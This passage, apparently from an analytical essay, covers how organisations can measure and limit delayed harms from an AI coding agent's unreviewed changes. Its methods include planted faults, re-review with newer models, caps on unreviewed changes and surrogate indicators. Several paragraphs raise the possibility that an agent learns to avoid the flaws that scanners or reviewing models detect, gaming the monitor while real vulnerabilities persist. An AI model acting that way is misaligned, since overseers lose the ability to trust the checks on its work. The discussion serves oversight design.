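Seeding also has risks. Steve McConnell (1997) warns that teams forget to remove the faults they planted, or introduce new errors while removing them. He recommends creating each fault by adding only one or two lines, and removing every planted fault before final testing and release. In code review, it is safer to plant faults in proposed changes and withdraw those changes before they are merged into the main code.

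Repeating the test every few months would also show whether reviewers are losing their skill, a decline that can make the agent look better if no one notices it.

### Checking old work with newer tools

An organisation can also review old changes again when a better model becomes available. In the test by Yang and colleagues, GPT-5.6 sol missed 117 of the 265 vulnerabilities. The newer GPT-6 sol found 58 of those and missed only four that the older model had found. A company that had relied on the older model would therefore have good reason to repeat its reviews.

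This could be much faster than waiting. Checking 10,000 unreviewed changes with GPT-6 sol would cost about $6,000 in model fees. If the model really catches 76% of flaws and found none in these changes, the effective record size after 90 days would rise from 294 to about 7,700, and the upper bound would fall from 1% to 0.04%.

Such a low bound would be too optimistic for most companies. It applies a catch rate from public C, C++ and Rust projects to one agent's code, and it is based on the assumption that every kind of flaw is equally easy to find. If the agent has learned to avoid the flaws that models can detect, most of its remaining flaws will be ones that models can't detect. People would also have to investigate the model's false alarms. Re-examination is still probably the best use of a modest budget, because it can remove flaws as well as measure them. Mosk saw no slowdown in repairs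 at the Glasswing firms, so a large company should be able to handle the extra work.

### Limiting the damage while flaws are hidden

The methods so far are meant to help a company learn the flaw rate sooner. The company can also limit how much harm flaws could do while the rate is unknown.

The company could cap the number of unreviewed changes whose flaws might still be undiscovered, weighting each change by the chance that a flaw in it would still be hidden. If the company can cope with ten hidden vulnerabilities and can rule out only flaw rates above 1%, the cap is 1,000 changes. At 111 changes a day, the agent would reach it in about nine days. After that, the agent could add unreviewed changes only as the weights of older ones fell. With a mean delay of 1,501 days, that would allow about two every three days, and people would have to review the rest. With a mean delay of 150 days, it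 would allow almost seven a day.

A cap this strict makes sense only where a mistake would do serious harm, such as in code that controls logins or payments. Its advantage is that an agent can't get further ahead of the evidence by working faster. A similar limit on unsold homes would have forced Zillow to slow its purchases until it had sold more homes and learned whether its prices were right.

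The company could also give the agent more freedom where people can undo its actions. If undoing a mistake costs $1,000 and prevents the rest of the harm, the break-even flaw rate in the original example rises from 0.1% to 10%, and the wait drops from 294 days to about 29. The company must judge whether it could still undo the action when it discovers the mistake, possibly years later. By then, other code may depend on the change, or customers' data may have been stolen, which nobody can undo.

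### When an early indicator can replace the wait

An early indicator would be the most convenient alternative, because the company could measure it on the day of the change. Medical researchers have studied when such an indicator can take the place of the outcome they care about. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed the best-known criterion in 1989. *Informed decision‐making*, a review of methods for evaluating such indicators, gives its central condition as

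λ_T(*t* | *S*, *Z*) = λ_T(*t* | *S*).

Here *Z* is the treatment, *S* is the early indicator up to time *t*, and λ_T is the rate at which the true outcome occurs. Once researchers know the indicator, knowing which treatment a patient received must not improve their prediction of the outcome. The indicator must also predict the outcome, and if the treatment affects the indicator, it must also affect the outcome.

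For AI-written code, the treatment could be the choice of agent, the indicator could be a scanner warning, and the outcome could be a vulnerability. Suppose 10% of an old agent's changes get a warning. Of the changes with a warning, 5% contain a vulnerability, compared with 0.5% of those without one, so the overall rate is 0.95%. A new agent gets warnings on 2% of its changes. If Prentice's condition holds, the new agent's vulnerability rate is 0.02 × 5% + 0.98 × 0.5%, or 0.59%.

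But the new agent may have learned to avoid whatever triggers the scanner. If 0.9% of its changes without a warning contain a vulnerability, its overall rate is 0.98%. In that case, warnings have fallen by four fifths while vulnerabilities have become slightly more common.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *The Surrogate Index*, developed a way to combine several early indicators into one prediction:

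1. Collect older cases in which both the early indicators and the eventual outcome are known.
2. Use them to work out a formula that predicts the outcome from the indicators.
3. Apply the formula to new cases in which only the indicators are available.
4. Compare the average prediction for people who received the treatment with the average for those who did not.

In a California job-training experiment with nine years of results, employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's long-term effect on employment. The standard errors were 35% smaller than those of estimates based on the actual long-term outcome.

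*The Proximal Surrogate Index* (2026) sets out three assumptions on which the method depends. The treated and untreated groups must be comparable, as they are in a randomised experiment. The indicators together must meet Prentice's condition. The relationship between indicators and outcome must be the same in the old and new cases. This last assumption is doubtful for a new AI agent, because the old cases come from people or earlier models that may make different mistakes.

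A hidden common cause can also make a short-term measure misleading. Careful maintainers may keep both warnings and vulnerabilities low, so the two would be closely linked in old data. But an agent that reduces warnings doesn't make the maintainers more careful, so vulnerabilities may not fall. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) explains that such a link can make a change that does long-term harm look beneficial in the short term. Statisticians call this the surrogate paradox.

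In the best-known medical example, doctors prescribed drugs to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack, because patients who have many of them are more likely to die suddenly. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, which *Have the Findings from Clinical Risk Prediction and Trials Any Key Messages* calls a landmark, compared three such drugs with a placebo to see whether they prevented sudden death. The drugs suppressed the extra beats, but more patients died on two of them, encainide and flecainide, than on the placebo.

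Facebook had a similar experience with software. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company removed some quality filters, including one against clickbait, for a random group of users. After one month these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4% more posts and other items. After two years they were less active than everyone else. A one-month trial would have supported removing the filters permanently.

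Reversals like this appear to be rare on online platforms. The 26 experts whose views Sigerson and colleagues gathered at a workshop largely agreed that short- and long-term effects usually point in the same direction. In 200 experiments at Netflix, decisions based on two weeks of data would have matched those based on two months 95% of the time. *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests* (2023), the study of those experiments, concludes that the benefit of running more tests probably outweighs the occasional mistake.

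That is a sensible choice for a streaming service, where a wrong decision usually does little harm and the company can reverse it. Two months is also much shorter than the delay for most security flaws. The workshop's experts agreed that a company can't validate an early indicator without some long experiments, and that an indicator works well only for changes similar to those it was tested on. They also explained that if users who are active on day 7 tend to be active on day 60, a team aiming to raise day-7 activity can send everyone a notification every seven days, without necessarily affecting day-60 activity. Similarly, developers who train an agent to produce fewer scanner warnings could reduce the warnings without necessarily reducing the security flaws.

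The studies of AI-written code have yet to show that warnings or measures of code structure meet Prentice's condition, so these indicators are better used to decide where to look than to decide when to stop looking. Some measurements need less justification because they test the danger more directly, such as calculating how much a portfolio would lose in a crash, or asking staff to do a task without AI. For each of the four harms, the evidence suggests a different division between what an organisation can relax and what it should keep:

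| Harm | Typical delay | Useful early indicator | What an organisation may relax after a clean record | What it should keep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vulnerabilities | About four years on average in the archive, perhaps less with AI search | Flaws found in deep review of a random sample | Human checks for visible faults, such as crashes, in low-risk code | AI security review of every change, and human review of code that handles permissions, secrets or outside input |
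| Technical debt | Months to years, but poorly measured | The time a person needs to make a typical change | Line-by-line review of small, isolated changes | Regular review of the program's overall structure |
| Compounding financial positions | Until a rare market event, which took seven years for XIV | The calculated loss in a severe market fall | Approval of individual trades within fixed limits | Limits on borrowing and on the largest possible loss |
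| Loss of institutional knowledge | Until someone needs the knowledge, which took about 18 years for Fogbank | How well people do the work without AI | Approval of routine work that people still practise | Regular work without AI, and training for new staff |
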